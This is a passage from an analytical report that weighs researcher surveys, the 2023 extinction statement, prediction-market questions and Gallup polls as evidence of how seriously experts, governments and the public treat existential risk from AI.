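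The answers also vary widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* notes that a quarter of respondents in December 2024 put the risk at 1% or below and another quarter at 25% or above. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. That seems too strong for the survey as a whole, since 72% agree about safety research, but it fairly describes the extinction estimates. Headlines in January 2024 nevertheless said researchers thought there was a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised this coverage.

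Small changes in wording also affect the answers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2023), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues randomly gave respondents one of three versions of the extinction question. The median estimate was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, but 10% for the same outcome caused by humans failing to control AI. Failing to control AI is one way that AI advances could lead to this outcome, so the second scenario cannot be more likely than the first. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but naming a cause seems to make the outcome feel more probable.

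The same problem affects the surveys' estimates of when human-level AI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that in 2023 two ways of asking the question gave medians more than 69 years apart. A difference of five percentage points between two editions of a survey is therefore weak evidence that researchers have changed their minds, although it is stronger if the questions were identical.

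### Who answered

Most of the researchers AI Impacts invited did not reply. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the estimates would be too high. Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% when organisers put a slightly altered version of the 2023 question to the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk.

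AI Impacts took steps to avoid this. Its *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025, explains that the invitations obscured the topic, that respondents were paid, and that 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end. So people probably did not quit when they saw the word "extinction". The team also looked up the demographics of non-respondents to see whether the sample was representative. This is useful, but researchers of the same age and nationality can still disagree about AI risk.

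*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by a separate team, reports a lower figure than the AI Impacts surveys. Its 2019 survey of 296 researchers, drawn from the same two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2016, found a median 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The often repeated claim that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5% or more therefore holds for the AI Impacts series but not for every survey.

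The survey probably underrepresents two groups who matter to Shah's forecast. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks its sample includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences the survey recruits from. Those companies probably employ many of the 1,000 best-paid researchers in industry. The team also does not recruit through conferences devoted to language, and Perez warned in 2020 that samples from the big machine-learning conferences would overstate agreement. This omission may matter less now that language models are a major topic at the machine-learning conferences too.

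### How close researchers are to Shah's threshold

Support for giving safety research more priority rose from just under half in 2016 to 72% in December 2024, which suggests movement toward agreement. Most of the rise came between 2016 and mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release and before anything that most people would call a warning shot. This timing fits Grace's picture of concern building gradually better than Shah's model, in which a striking event comes first.

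But respondents can want more research without understanding the problem or giving anything up, so their support can mean little. In the 2016 survey, for example, respondents read an excerpt from an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. As one of Shah's commenters noted, 70% thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but only 8.4% thought that working on it was more valuable than working on other problems in the field.

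Researchers also disagree about whether to slow down. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. According to Portfolio, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Support for "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%. These answers do not show how many researchers would fail Shah's third question, because it concerns only the final step to superintelligence, and someone who wants faster progress could still pass it.

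Researchers seem furthest from a majority on Shah's second question. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with AI safety ideas. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a blog post, reports that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the three ideas on Shah's list. If the same were true of Shah's 2,000 researchers, and he required them to know all three ideas, the fraction could not exceed 0.21 even if every informed researcher agreed with him.

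That ceiling may be wrong. Field's sample is small, and prominent researchers get asked about AI risk more often than others, which gives them a reason to read about it. A person can also understand that a machine might resist being switched off without knowing the technical term, and Shah planned to have conversations rather than test vocabulary. Still, 21% is far below 50%, so his threshold had probably not been met by the end of 2024, and unfamiliarity was probably a bigger reason than disagreement.

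| Shah's question | Nearest survey evidence | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Is the work related to AGI? | None of these surveys counts only such researchers | They cover a much wider range of AI work |
| Do they understand the concerns? | 21% had heard of instrumental convergence | Knowing a term is not the same as understanding the idea |
| Would they wait for a solution before building superintelligent AGI? | 72% want more safety research and 34% prefer a slower pace | Neither answer makes building conditional on a solution |

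### What researchers worry about most

Asking people for the probability of extinction directs their attention to extinction. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *What are AI researchers worried about?* by asking thousands of researchers an open-ended question in the summer of 2024: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use came first with about 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

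O'Donovan and colleagues object that the AI Impacts series treats researchers as having privileged access to the future, that asking for a probability hides researchers' uncertainty and diversity, and that the organisation behind the series focuses on existential risk. Grace criticises their survey in turn. AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at only 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. Both figures are right, because 7,595 of the 99,516 people invited started the survey but the final analysis used only 4,260 responses.

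The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than this argument suggests. A researcher can put the chance of human extinction at 10% and still worry most about fraud. Portfolio makes a similar point. The AI Impacts survey also found that 83% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. In both surveys, then, researchers were much less concerned about existential risk than about misinformation. The main disagreement is over whether this makes existential risk unimportant.

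How researchers rank AI's risks may matter more to institutions than the probability they assign to existential catastrophe. Ministers who ask their scientific advisers what to work on first will hear about deepfakes and cybercrime. Most researchers also remain positive about AI overall. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

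These surveys all predate the incidents of 2026, which may or may not be the warning shot Shah expected. There is one later poll, by the news site Cybernews, which questioned only 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) apparently describes the same poll, and reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development.

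This is higher than the 34% who preferred a slower pace in December 2024, but the comparison is poor because the questions differ and a sample of 103 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, even if it is random. Among the same respondents, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

The meaning of "catastrophic" also varies between such polls. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. The study's examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Humanity could recover from either, so the result is less alarming than it sounds next to those from AI Impacts.

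### The 2023 extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement for experts and public figures to sign. Signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes the statement in full.

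The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most celebrated researchers, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The organisers wanted to create common knowledge that many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A public list of respected names addresses the embarrassment that Yudkowsky had blamed for inaction. But the statement doesn't indicate how close the danger is, which he also wanted from a fire alarm.

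A signature shows that a person is willing to publicly call extinction from AI a serious problem, but not how likely they think it is. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign as sincerely as someone who puts it at 50%. The list also cannot show what share of researchers agree, because the signatories selected themselves. They signed as individuals, so even a chief executive's signature did not commit the company.

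The statement is also easier to accept than Shah's third question, because it includes neither a problem that needs solving nor a request to hold off building anything. The three executives could sign it and go on building more powerful systems without contradicting its words. It is an unusual case on the five levels of seriousness because the signatories asked the world to treat the risk as a priority, but signing required about as little of them as mentioning the risk would have.

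Some well-known researchers have since made more specific claims. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable, though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times). In 2013 Paul Christiano had pictured people solving the control problem gradually. By 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

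Others were unconvinced. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who objected that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thought that an AI's attempt to make a deadly virus would probably fail, because each step has to happen in the right order and under the right conditions. Khlaaf's objection applies to every route to extinction, not only engineered viruses, and it would remain even if every signatory of the 2023 statement named a probability.

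### What scientific bodies wrote

In 2009 a panel of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, reported overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, and about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. It still recommended more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems. This report counts the panel as having mentioned the risk.

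In 2025, a second AAAI panel published a report on the future of AI research. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, 76% of the 475 people it surveyed thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That is a reason not to worry yet, but the survey predates the rapid advances of 2026. The survey also found that 77% would put systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. Someone could hold that preference out of caution without thinking that AGI could end humanity.

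Governments have gone further than the AAAI in asking scientists for a collective judgement. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025 with Bengio as chair, recorded that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but worth attention because it would be so severe. The 2026 edition, as described earlier, came closer to acknowledging the risk directly, but neither edition claims that scientists agree. The 2026 edition also cites both the AI Impacts survey and Field's, so its account of divided expert opinion is not fully independent of those surveys.

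The United Nations General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. The panel is meant to assess research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and to report without recommending particular policies. It could fulfil this broad mandate well while hardly discussing extinction. Its creation shows that governments want scientific advice about AI, but it is weak evidence of how seriously they take existential risk.

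*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) begins by stating that the question of human extinction has moved from the margins to mainstream scientific and policy debate. Leading journals have published both sides of that debate. In June 2023, four weeks after the extinction statement, an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. In May 2024, *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in which Bengio, Hinton and 23 others warned that unchecked AI could lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity.

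An editorial gives a journal's own opinion, whereas an article by outside researchers shows only that the editors thought the argument worth printing. In its editorial, *Nature* had taken a position against emphasising the risk, while *Science* had given researchers who favoured emphasising it a prominent place to make their case.

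## Prediction-market questions about official recognition of the risk

Shah's forecast depended on interviews that nobody is known to have run. Forecasting sites try to avoid that problem by asking about things that leave a public record, such as speeches and statutes. The clearest examples on official recognition of existential risk come from Metaculus and Manifold. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a question. Manifold is a prediction market where people bet with a play currency called mana, and whoever wrote a question normally decides how it resolves.

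### The probability the US government would state

Barnett (2023), in *What credence will the US government assign to existential risk from AI*, asked Metaculus forecasters what probability the US government would give, before 2025, to an existential catastrophe from AI in the next 30 years. Twenty-two people answered, with a community forecast of 0.00655, or about 1 in 150. They were predicting what officials would say, so the forecast is weak evidence of how dangerous they thought AI was. Someone who put the risk at 20% could still have entered 0.5% if they expected officials to dismiss it.

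The question resolved as ambiguous on 1 January 2025. On Metaculus, this can mean either that reports conflict or that the available material lacks the needed information. The second is more likely here, because no US agency is known to have published such a number.

Even a published probability might not have settled the question. If an analyst at the Department of Energy had written "2%" in an annex while the president called the idea nonsense, someone would have had to decide which of them spoke for the government. An agency can also worry about a risk but refuse to put a probability on it. O'Donovan and colleagues objected that asking researchers for a probability hides their uncertainty, and a cautious civil servant might well agree.

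The simplest repair is to name a document. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has a good model. It asks whether the next draft of the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US standards agency NIST, will mention existential risk or AI takeover. Anyone can open the draft and look. Barnett wanted a number, though, and that takes two questions:

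1. Before 2025, will a US federal agency publish a document that gives, in the agency's own name, a numerical probability of human extinction or permanent loss of control from AI?
2. If so, what is the highest probability that any such document gives?

If no agency published a number, Metaculus would annul the second question and score everyone on the first. It already does something similar with conditional pairs, in which one question counts only if another turns out a certain way. Forecasters who had expected no number would then have received credit in January 2025.

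The answer to the new version would stay at "no" if an agency described extinction as a real possibility in plain words but gave no figure. Such a description is what acknowledgement means on the five levels of seriousness, so forecasters would need a third question, about the agency's words, to catch it.

### The State of the Union address

In Metaculus' *Will a U.S. President's State of the Union address mention the issue*, forecasters predict whether a president will mention existential risk from AI in this annual speech to Congress before various years. The answer for 2025 was no. The forecast for 2030 has barely changed, and the one for 2040 has fallen slightly.

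| Date of forecast | Mention before 2030 | Mention before 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 41% | 73% |
| September 2025 | 40% | 67% |
| November 2025 | 40% | 69% |

By September 2025, 62 people had forecast, which makes this one of the better-attended questions on the subject.

A 41% chance over several years is easier to judge as a chance per speech. If every speech has the same chance *p* of containing a mention, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one mention in *n* speeches is

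1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

There are five annual speeches from 2025 to 2029. Setting the expression equal to 0.41 gives (1 − p)⁵ = 0.59, so *p* is about 10%. However, a president's speech just after taking office is not formally a State of the Union address. Leaving out 2025 and 2029 gives three speeches, and *p* rises to about 16%.

In December 2024, forecasters gave a 59% chance of no mention before 2030 and a 27% chance of none before 2040. These figures imply that if there is no mention before 2030, the chance of one in the following ten years is 1 − 0.27/0.59, or 54%.

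| Period | Speeches counted | Implied chance per speech |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | All 5 | 10% |
| 2025–2029 | 3 formal addresses | 16% |
| 2030–2039 | All 10 | 7.5% |
| 2030–2039 | 8 formal addresses | 9% |

The fall in the chance per speech is odd, since most people who worry about AI expect it to matter more in the 2030s. Forecasters may not know how willing presidents are to discuss the end of humanity on television. Several years of silence would then be evidence that presidents are unwilling, and would lower the odds for each later speech. Or the forecasters may have thought less carefully about 2040.

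In February 2026, President Trump gave the first formal State of the Union address after these forecasts. It lasted 108 minutes, the longest such speech ever. According to Axios' *Trump goes quiet on AI in State of the Union address* (2026), he brought up AI twice, in about 200 of 10,600 words. He briefly mentioned his wife's education initiative and announced a plan to make technology companies build or buy their own electricity supplies for data centres. Jones (2026), in *Trump’s State of the Union address largely skips AI*, had expected him to cover competition with China and job losses as well, but he did not. Neither account reports any mention of extinction or loss of control.

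The silence in 2026 should have lowered the forecast somewhat. The November 2025 forecast of 40% before 2030 implied a chance of about 16% for each of the three formal addresses still to come. After the first had passed, the other two had a combined chance of 29%, or 32% if the 2029 speech counts as well. A forecaster with no other news would therefore have moved from 40% to about 30%. But the forecasts had implied roughly an 84% chance of silence in 2026, so the silence is weak evidence about whether the forecasters were right.

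It is also unclear how much a "yes" would show, since a president who raised the fear only to mock it would still have mentioned the issue. Axios complained that the remarks on electricity addressed only a present-day concern, but such a speech is meant to cover concerns like household bills, and an administration could restrict AI heavily without mentioning it there.

### Famous people and press briefings

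The kind of official recognition that American forecasters were waiting for has already happened in Europe. In her 2023 State of the Union address, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Her speech settled part of the Manifold question *Which famous people will name AI as an existential threat before 2026*, which a user wrote in December 2023 after Pope Francis warned that some uses of AI "may pose a risk to our survival".

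A person's public statement counted only if a credible news source reported it, or if the person made it in an interview or in their own writing. The definition of existential risk was broader than this report's and included permanent totalitarian rule. Discrimination, election tampering and serious economic damage did not qualify.

The main difficulty was deciding what counted as "naming" a threat. The author ruled that it would not count if a politician merely asked an expert about the danger at a hearing, or if Tom Cruise named it in a *Mission: Impossible* film. Von der Leyen counted because she had presented existential risk from AI as a possibility without dismissing it, although the author conceded that she had not necessarily called AI an existential risk herself. Vladimir Putin also counted, for comparing AI to nuclear weapons and their capacity to "drive humanity to extinction".

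In July 2025 traders gave Pope Leo XIV a 45% chance of joining the list before the end of that year, Donald Trump 23% and Xi Jinping 20%. The people on the list only mentioned the risk, which is the lowest level of seriousness, and most of them don't lead an institution. Von der Leyen's case is stronger because she was setting out the Commission's plans, but she was quoting somebody else's statement, which doesn't commit the Commission to anything.

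By contrast, odelaney and Wildeford (2024) left no room for interpretation in *How many times will "artificial intelligence" be mentioned*, which asked for the number of mentions in White House press briefings during 2024. The 19 forecasters' final forecast was 20.5 mentions, and the actual count was 19. This was the most accurate forecast of the group but probably the least informative, because 19 mentions in a year is fewer than two a month, and they could all have been about deepfakes or computer chips. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) lists mentions in political speeches among its "very noisy proxies", and counting mentions in briefings seems no better.

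### Binding rules

Questions about law come closer to constraint. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Manifold's *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions* grew out of it, with a deadline of 1 January 2025. A "yes" required all of the following:

- a commitment in an executive order, a federal law or a binding decision by an agency
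- a clear threshold for which training runs were large enough to count
- a start date
- an actual restriction, such as a permit that developers must obtain first or penalties for ignoring safety requirements

The question resolved "no" after 80 people had traded on it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 shows why the last requirement mattered. The order required companies to tell the government about training runs above a set threshold, but not to get permission before starting them. A looser question about "regulating large training runs" might have led to a dispute over whether the order counted.

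Even these criteria leave gaps. They cover only the commitment, not its enforcement, so an order that the next president revoked a month later would have counted. They also don't require any particular motive, so a permit system meant to keep American technology from China would have counted as much as one meant to prevent extinction.

The title of Metaculus' *Will global-catastrophic-risk-focused evaluation of certain AI systems by accredited bodies become mandatory* gives global catastrophic risk as the motive for evaluation. The question covers the United States before 2035. The table lists its forecasts alongside those for some related questions, including Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, which runs until the end of 2026.

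| Would the US government do this? | Date of forecast | People | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate catastrophic-risk evaluations before 2035 | October 2024 | 27 | 60% |
| The same | December 2024 | 26 | 62% |
| The same | June 2026 | 34 | 45% |
| Mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029 | June 2026 | 167 | 35% |
| Pass a cybersecurity law for AI models before 2030 | June 2026 | 59 | 85% |
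| Impose a new AI safety requirement on private companies in 2026 | May 2026 | 34 | 26% |

Forecasters gave an 85% chance that Congress would require developers to protect their models from thieves and hackers, but only a 45% chance that anyone would have to test those models for catastrophic dangers, even though the second question allowed five more years. They apparently expected the government to act on problems related to existential risk before existential risk itself. The comparison is rough because different people answered the two questions.

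The forecast for mandatory evaluations fell by 17 points between December 2024 and June 2026. The change of president in January 2025 is an obvious possible cause, but the drop may partly reflect a change in which forecasters took part. In December 2024 the median was 62% and the mean only 54%, so some forecasters must already have been much more doubtful than the rest.

A good legal question takes a lot of drafting, as the 2026 question shows. It counts only requirements intended to prevent material harm from a model's general capabilities or from its misuse, such as risk assessments, incident reporting or limits on access. The requirements must apply because of a model's general capabilities, so a rule for medical chatbots would not count. It also excludes rules on privacy, copyright and government purchasing. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation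 that substantively regulates* similarly addresses borderline cases, explaining that a law against publishing AI-generated intimate images does not directly regulate AI systems.

Neither question requires lawmakers to have existential risk in mind. A new duty to report chatbot fraud to a regulator might satisfy the 2026 criteria if it applied to all the most capable models. The questions can measure whether the government will bind AI developers at all, which is necessary but not sufficient for constraint.

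At a two-day workshop on AI policy, a group of experts and professional forecasters recruited by Metaculus also thought meaningful US action before 2027 was unlikely. They thought an AI incident would make it more likely.

### Whether the risk "seems to be handled seriously"

Manifold's *Will AI xrisk seem to be handled seriously* is the most direct attempt to ask about seriousness itself ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). It closes at the end of 2026. On 2 November 2025, with 43 traders, the price stood at 23%. The author wrote it at a time when OpenAI and DeepMind had just published documents on extreme risks, and wondered whether this marked a turning point. They warned that the answer would be subjective, but expected a "yes" to require four things:

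1. The leading AI companies openly treat existential risk as a central matter, for instance by having research teams on it or discussing it at length in documents for politicians.
2. Somebody deals with the danger of a developer acting alone. Progress towards an international organisation that could stop such a developer would do, and so would a world in which everyone capable of building dangerous AI takes the risk seriously.
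3. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta and a well-known sceptic, changes his mind or loses his influence there on this subject.
4. The companies and organisations involved absorb the lessons of *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, a 2022 essay by John Wentworth on LessWrong. Engineers normally build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth argued that AI is most likely to kill people in cases where this doesn't work, because the problem stays hidden or the first failure is fatal.

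Open acknowledgement of the risk by companies seems the easiest condition to consider met. The heads of three leading companies had signed the extinction statement, and the two documents that inspired the question came from companies, though acknowledging the risk is different from acting on it. It is unclear whether *all* the major developers must acknowledge the risk for the condition to be met.

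The condition about LeCun has probably been met, because he announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start his own company. That would end most of his influence there whether or not he or Meta had become any more worried. The author presumably chose him as a proxy for the attitude of a large and sceptical company, but his departure is poor evidence of that attitude.

A "yes" is hard to justify on the danger of a lone developer. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI cannot stop anyone from building anything. The alternative, that every plausible developer in every country takes existential risk seriously, seems even further away, given how divided researchers themselves are. A generous author could still answer "yes" on this point by counting almost any diplomatic talks as "active progress", but talks do not prevent dangerous projects, which is the stated purpose.

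Wentworth's lessons are the hardest to check. A company would have to prepare for failures that its tests cannot reveal, perhaps by refusing to build certain systems, and no single document could prove that it had done so. The condition also applies to whatever arrangement handles lone developers, and if no such arrangement exists, there is nobody to learn the lessons.

On this reading, a fair author would resolve the question "no". The price of 23% looks too high even without hindsight. If the four conditions were independent, each would need a 69% chance on average to give 23% overall. They are not independent, since companies would probably speak openly in a world that creates a powerful international body, and this makes a higher price more reasonable. The author also promised to resolve "yes" for any equally powerful approach that they had not thought of. Still, 69% is high for an international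 body with the power to stop a rogue developer.

Some of the author's answers to traders make the result harder to interpret. A "yes" does not require Yudkowsky's approval, but the answer becomes "no" if AI safety researchers point out severe gaps in the criteria. If they persuade the author that AI is more dangerous than previously believed, this will not count against a "yes", because the author will judge by the level of danger that the original criteria implied. The author applied the same rule to a world where AI proved safer than feared and developers were proceeding with enough caution, and said that it would not qualify. So a "no" might mean that people were careless, or that they were careful enough about a smaller danger.

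One trader asked whether the author thought biological risks or nuclear weapons were being handled seriously. The author doubted the comparison meant much and did not know those fields well enough to say, so traders have no example of a risk that passes the test.

### Resolution councils

A resolution council is a person or group, named in advance, who settles a question by judgement. *Long list of AI questions* uses one for questions that no document could answer. In one, the council would rate the response of regulators in the United States, the European Union or China as very lax, lax, stringent or very stringent. In another, it would say whether that response had been good or bad for AI risk. Metaculus has its own councils for questions it thinks could be among the most important 1% on the site.

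A council could have resolved Barnett's question. Suppose five former officials had read the public record in January 2025 and each written down the probability it implied. If they had answered 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%, the question would have resolved at the median, 0.5%, and all 22 forecasters would have received a score.

Those five answers also show that the method is flawed, because the forecasters would have been predicting the opinions of five people, and a different five might have produced 3%. Safety researchers would probably call some rules lax that industry lawyers would call stringent. Standards can also drift, so a council that meets in 2040 may understand "stringent" quite differently from the people who wrote the question.

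Some of this is fixable. The question could include worked examples of each rating, as the imaginary ministry illustrates the five levels of seriousness. Members could vote before discussing the case and publish every vote, so readers see the spread as well as the median. A wide spread would mean that the question was still too vague.

Another option is to automate the process. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and resolves forecasting questions in large numbers. Software like this could apply one standard to thousands of official documents and would have no bets on the outcome, but it could not have found a probability that the US government never published.

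### How much weight the forecasts can bear

Except for the question on safety checks, which had 167 forecasters, each of these questions had fewer than a hundred, so a few newcomers can move the median a lot. The question on mandatory evaluations went from 26 forecasters to 34. If all eight newcomers were more pessimistic than everyone already there, the median would drop to about where the ninth or tenth most pessimistic of the original 26 had been. The drop would be larger still with the extra weight Metaculus gives to recent forecasts. The fall from 62% to 45% on this question therefore shouldn't be attributed entirely to bad news about Washington.

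Markets with only a few traders are less reliable, because their prices are little more than those traders' opinions. In January 2026, a duplicate of the Manifold question on AI safety requirements stood at 37% with three traders. The main version stood at 26% in May with 34 traders, though some of the difference may be due to the months between the two readings.

The forecasters are also paid little. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* points out that most of them are hobbyists, and that Metaculus's scoring encouraged people to answer many questions rather than study a few. The essay also warns that scoring rules often discourage forecasters from sharing what they know. These problems matter more for a question about the US government's internal views than for one about an election, where newspapers report most of the relevant facts.

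Manifold uses play money, called mana, which weakens the incentive to correct a bad price. In July 2025 its traders put a 4% chance on the footballer Lionel Messi naming AI as an existential threat before the end of the year, though nobody can have had much reason to expect this. Betting against it would have earned about 4% in mana after a five-month wait, so the price stayed where it was. On the question about training runs, the most successful trader made a profit of 199 mana, while newcomers to the site are offered 1,000 to start trading. Small probabilities on Manifold are therefore best read as meaning only "unlikely".

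The 23% probability that the risk would be handled seriously may have the same problem. Someone who thought the true chance was 10% could have bought "no" shares at 77 and expected them to be worth 90 on average, a return of 17% over fourteen months. That return is attractive in dollars, but less so in mana when the payout also depends on one stranger's judgement.

Authors who resolve their own questions can also bet on them. The author of the question about famous people promised to avoid positions large enough to impair their judgement. Yet the comment announcing the ruling on Putin is tagged with a purchase of 8,000 mana on "yes", apparently by the same person. The ruling looks right, given what Putin said, but in a closer case, like von der Leyen's, traders who had bet the other way would have had good reason to object. The Manifold question about AI safety requirements in 2026 avoids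 this conflict of interest because it resolves to whatever answer Metaculus reaches.

A weakness of neutral administrators is that they may decline to answer. Metaculus left Barnett's question unscored because the record did not support any answer, while the Manifold question's author will almost certainly rule on whether the world handled the risk seriously. The price of the Manifold question is best understood as a forecast of the author's opinion, and only indirectly as a forecast about institutions.

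Few of these questions have resolved, and most of the yes-or-no answers about governments so far are "no". This record gives good scores to forecasters who always predict that nothing will happen. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* illustrates the problem with a catastrophe that has a 2% chance of occurring each year. It will take 50 years to occur on average, and until then people who said 0% will have a better score than people who correctly said 2%. Forecasts of a sudden change in how governments treat AI could have the same problem. Forecasters who had learned to expect governments to stay silent would be the last to predict the change, and the questions resolved so far cannot show whether they are right to expect silence.

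## Forecasts of public concern checked against polls

Elected politicians have a reason to act on whatever decides votes, so some forecasters predict public concern about AI and treat it as a proxy for political pressure. Questions about polls are also more likely to be scored, because pollsters publish new figures regularly, whereas Barnett's question about the US government ended without a score. Metaculus (2023) combined politics and public concern in a conditional question about whether discussion of AI in the 2024 presidential debates would affect when concern about AI went mainstream.

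Political pressure depends on salience, which is how prominent an issue is in people's minds relative to others. A voter who dislikes AI but chooses candidates based on grocery prices gives politicians no reason to regulate it. Senior congressional staff seem to think most voters are like this. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% of them included inflation and the cost of living among the three issues they expected to matter most to Americans in the November 2026 elections, while 6% included AI and data centres.

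The share of people who call a problem the most important is an imperfect measure of how seriously institutions take it. In September 2026 only 1% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that terrorism was the country's most important problem, yet the US government spends heavily on preventing it.

### How Gallup's question works

Most of these forecasts depend on a question that George Gallup first asked Americans about 90 years ago. Gallup (2026) gives the current wording as "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers don't offer a list of answers, so people have to answer in their own words. Newsbomb's *Gallup*, a Greek article about the first worldwide version of the question, attributes the question's predictive power to this open form.

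In July 2026 Gallup asked 1,200 adults the question by telephone. It sorts the replies into categories, and the closest one to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". The fit is poor because a complaint about children's phones could presumably go there, while a fear that AI will destroy jobs could go under unemployment. People can name several problems, so July's answers added up to 133%.

In September 2026, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 30% of Americans named the government or poor leadership as the country's top problem, 13% named the cost of living and 10% named immigration. Technology got 1%, as did abortion, crime and the environment.

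Shares this small are hard to measure. Gallup's margin of error of four percentage points applies to answers that about half of people give. For an answer that 1% of people give, the margin is roughly

4 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 0.8 points

Gallup also rounds to whole percentages and prints an asterisk for anything above zero but below 0.5%. From November 2025 to September 2026, technology got 1% in December, April, August and September, and an asterisk in the other seven months. In a sample of 1,200, twelve people would be reported as 1% and five as an asterisk, so these changes could easily be chance.

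### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The website AI Digest ran a survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, asking people to forecast AI's test scores, its dangerous capabilities, AI companies' revenue and public concern by the end of 2025. AI Digest found its 421 respondents mainly through posts on X and its newsletter.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that helped analyse the results, describes the respondents as fairly junior. Of the 73% who claimed professional or academic experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. The respondents were probably more worried than the researchers in the AI Impacts survey of the same winter, whose median answer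 to a similar question was 10%.

One question asked what percentage of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, a market on the same question, uses the average of the four most recent monthly Gallup results at the end of 2025. If Gallup added a separate category for AI, the market would add the two shares together, provided that no respondent could be in both. Otherwise, it would use the larger share.

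AI Digest told respondents that recent results had been around or below 0.5%. Their median forecast was 2%, and the result was 0.625%.

That result is less precise than it looks. AI Digest probably calculated it by counting each asterisk as 0.5% and averaging three of them with December's 1%, which gives exactly 0.625%. But an asterisk can stand for a figure close to zero, and a rounded 1% can stand for anything from 0.5% to just under 1.5%. The average of Gallup's unrounded figures could have been anywhere from about 0.13% to 0.75%, and sampling error widens the range further. The median forecast was too high in any case. Repeating the 0.38% average from the last four months of 2024 would have produced a much closer forecast.

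A forecast of 2% was not absurd, since education, crime and race relations were all at that level in April 2025. Some respondents who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and worries about AI safety to sharply increase public attention. Epoch AI suspects that many others gave the question little thought and chose a round number.

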